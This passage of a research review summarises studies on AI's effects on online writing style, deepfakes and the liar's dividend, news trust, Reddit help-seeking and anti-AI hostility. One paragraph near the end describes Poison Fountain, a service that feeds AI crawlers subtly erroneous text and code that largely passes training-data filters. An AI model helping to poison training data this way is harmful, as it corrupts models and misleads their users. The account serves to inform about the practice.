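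Differences in what people ask for can explain both results. Someone who asks for a rewrite supplies the ideas, so the model mainly changes the wording, whereas someone who asks for a page about blocked drains leaves both the ideas and the wording to the model.

Rewriting also hid clues about the writers, making programs that infer people's characteristics from their writing six percentage points less accurate. For example, the link between pronoun use and extraversion weakened, though the link between negative words and neuroticism remained. Hiding clues makes it harder for psychologists to find signs of illness in people's writing, but it also helps job applicants who would rather not reveal their personality in a cover letter.

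Newer models may make writing styles more or less uniform than these older ones did. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review of earlier research, argues that the problem grows as more people rely on the same models, which favor the dominant styles in their training data.

However, Dolezal and colleagues note that AI can help non-native speakers and people who struggle with writing take part online. For example, an engineer who would not otherwise have published in English adds a new point of view, even if her writing sounds like everyone else's.

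### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can dismiss real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such a lie the liar's dividend. For example, a councilor filmed promising to keep a bus route could later vote to cut it and say the video is a deepfake.

In an international criminal trial, a commander could falsely claim that a recording of him giving an unlawful order was made with a clone of his voice. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that this challenge could help him procedurally even if it never persuaded the judges.

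*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) is the largest test of the idea. In five experiments, over 15,000 Americans learned about real scandals involving four politicians, mostly from text but sometimes from video. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story fake and either claimed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed opponents.

In survey experiments, politicians gained support by falsely calling true scandal stories misinformation when the evidence was text. This worked whether they said the truth was uncertain or blamed their opponents, and both lies worked better than silence or an apology. They mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents worked in one study. The lies generally didn't reduce trust in the media.

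Calling a story fake was at least as effective as simply denying it. But politicians were denying stories long before deepfakes, so we can't blame AI for the liar's dividend (the benefit of dismissing true stories as fake) without knowing how much the deepfake excuse adds to an ordinary denial.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find that politicians could benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and said the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology.

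That is a big difference, but an apology confirms the accusation, so it should make a politician look worse. The experiment didn't compare either response with staying silent or simply denying the accusation. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that people thinking the video was fake accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point benefit, or about a sixth. Most of the dividend may therefore have come from not admitting to being drunk at work. As in the American experiments, the lie had no direct effect on trust in the media.

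Politics may affect people's trust in recordings more than technology does. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a tweet with a recording supposedly of Sudan's General al-Burhan discussing an attack on civilians. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated. Most commenters distrusted it, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. People mainly judged the recording by its source and by whether the story suited their politics. People who would deny a real video for political reasons may not need deepfakes as an excuse.

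### Do warnings about fakes reduce trust?

Warnings about fakes are common. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports the deepfake expert Hany Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake. People who take such warnings seriously might stop trusting anything, or might rely more on sources they already trust.

The best evidence comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), which reports a field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. One of the researchers works for the newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes, assigned at random.

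One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The comparison group saw only real pictures and had to say which countries they came from. The first group got 28% of the questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers. The comparison group got 88% right.

People who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations, while their trust in news sources fell by only 0.05. The drop in trust is 0.1 in the 2025 working paper by Campante and colleagues. Trust in the Süddeutsche fell by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 out of 3.

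Yet they read the newspaper more. Their daily visits rose by 2.5% relative to the comparison group over the next three days, and the effect faded over a few weeks. Five months later, the AI group was slightly over one percentage point more likely to still subscribe, which amounts to about a third fewer cancellations.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Fakes make every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can limit the damage. A reader may therefore trust it a little less and still find it more valuable, because the alternatives have worsened more.

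This result is encouraging for good newspapers, but it may not extend far beyond them. The extra visits came from heavy readers, and light readers didn't change their habits. Someone without a trusted newspaper might read less news instead. The quiz may also have worked partly as an advertisement, by showing that the newspaper knew which pictures were real.

The change in attitudes may not last, either. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different and much smaller sample, found no effect on concern or trust. That sample was large enough to detect an increase in concern as large as the original one, but not a drop in trust as small as 0.05 standard deviations. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* describes a larger trial that uses videos, with about 150,000 subscribers to a German news outlet.

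Suspicion of AI can also hurt outlets that haven't used it. In Adena, Alabrese and colleagues' *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, 2,870 British adults read the same article with either a news agency's photo or a similar AI image. The image made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But many participants thought the real photo was AI-generated, and those who believed their image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photo was real. The experiment randomized the images, not the beliefs, so some people may have suspected AI because they already disliked the outlet.

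### Do people still ask each other for help?

If chatbots answer people's questions, people may stop asking each other. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examines whether this happened in 26 Reddit communities where people ask practical questions, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport. It compares them with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants, where people mostly share projects and photos that a chatbot can't replace.

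They compared December 2021 to May 2022 with the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's launch:

effect = change in advice communities − change in hobby communities

Anything that affected all of Reddit cancels out. The estimate was a 5.1% rise in posts asking for advice, with an interval from a 3.4% decline to a 14.5% rise.

The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT. To test this, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. For advice communities, the average false effect was close to zero, though estimates for individual dates ranged from a 12% fall to a 10% rise. Even if ChatGPT's launch coincided with a false rise of 10%, that rise would have hidden a decline of only about 4%.

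The earlier dates mattered more for communities such as r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask questions out of curiosity. These communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year for at least five years before ChatGPT's launch, so the 18% fall in their posts relative to the hobby groups after the launch isn't clear evidence that people switched to chatbots.

AI posts could have replaced human ones and kept the totals steady. To check, Ibrahim and Zaki ran a detector on 274,411 posts from before ChatGPT and from 2024 and 2025. The AI share rose only about two to three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. That difference would have had to be 5.1 points to offset an 8.3% decline in human posts, the smallest decline earlier research had reported for Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki found no extra rise in AI comments in advice communities, but their detectors could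 barely recognize comments by some newer models, so it's less certain that people are still writing the answers.

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, seems to have fared worse. Ibrahim and Zaki cite two estimates of how much ChatGPT reduced activity there, 14% and 25%. They suspect that existing trends distorted such estimates, but they didn't reanalyze Stack Overflow, so their Reddit result doesn't refute those estimates.

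The difference between the two sites could also be real. A programmer can run a chatbot's code and see at once whether it works, while someone with a bad landlord may want to hear from people who have had one. One study found no decline in Reddit's programming communities, which suggests that people go there for company as well as answers.

Wikipedia is a different case because far more people read it than edit it. In a 2025 study that Ibrahim and Zaki also cite, Lyu and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had only limited effects on contributions. Readership could still fall if chatbots repeat Wikipedia's content without sending people to the site, and this could eventually leave it with fewer editors, since new editors come from its readers.

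The study counted posts rather than people, so the total could have stayed steady even as experienced members left and newcomers replaced them. When someone asks a chatbot instead of a forum, the answer isn't posted where the next person with the same problem can find it.

### Hostility towards AI and the people who use it

AI content can also make people unpleasant to each other. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 Reddit communities that exist to oppose, defend or argue about AI, along with four general AI communities. GPT-5.4-mini labeled posts from November 2022 to June 2026 using Perspective's definition of toxicity. It labeled 30.0% of posts toxic in the 21 communities and 4.4% in the general ones. Compared with human labels, about a quarter of the posts it labeled toxic weren't, and it missed about a fifth of the toxic ones, so these errors partly cancel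 out.

The hostility also appears in pro-AI communities, where the rate was 35.6%, compared with 29.1% in anti-AI ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Most of the abuse targeted people. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked opponents of AI, and in anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked its supporters. Some smaller communities mainly attacked the technology. In r/clankers, named after an insult for robots, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked AI systems or their output.

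Communities devoted to a quarrel will naturally be nastier than general ones, so these figures don't show that AI has made Reddit as a whole more toxic. But the quarrel has grown, from 124 posts in these communities in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, according to the cleaned data. At the rates Zhang and colleagues report, toxic posts rose from about 30 a month to about 1,400.

Some opponents of AI also make the web less accurate on purpose. A service called Poison Fountain feeds AI companies' crawlers text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues found defects such as made-up facts or broken logic in two-thirds of the code samples they checked, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a standard filter for training data. Other tools trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. Material from both kinds of tool has reached Common Crawl, the archive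 used for the largest counts of AI text.

Few people seem to go as far as data poisoning, which was involved in only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues found people discussing. Artists more often discussed tools such as Glaze, which alter their pictures slightly to make them harder for models to learn from. People who posted about such actions were also less likely to write toxic posts than others in the same community.

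### Why people expect worse

Dolezal and colleagues asked about 300 American adults about each of the changes they tested. Most people expected all of them. The shares who agreed were:

- 83% that individual writing styles are disappearing
- 72% that online writing feels increasingly sanitized and artificially cheerful
- 70% that articles give answers without linking to sources
- 61% that the range of ideas is shrinking
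- 61% that content is getting longer while saying less

The web data clearly supported only the second and fourth.

The survey probably overstates people's pessimism because every statement described something getting worse, and people tend to agree with survey statements. Excluding neutral answers, people with an unfavorable view of AI agreed with the statements 91% of the time, compared with 71% for everyone else. People who rarely used AI also agreed more often than regular users (88% to 76%). Infrequent users may be judging AI mainly by its reputation, although regular users have a reason to defend their habits.

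People are also poor at recognizing AI content, as the Süddeutsche quiz showed, so they may blame it for dull writing by humans.

But the public could be right about style, where their beliefs differ most from what studies have measured. Readers can notice that pages sound alike without knowing which ones are AI-generated, and Sourati and colleagues found that models narrow people's style. Readers also spend much of their time on social media, which the website study didn't cover. Researchers could test this by giving people two batches of undated pages on the same subjects, one from before ChatGPT and one from this year, and asking which batch sounds more like the work of a single author.
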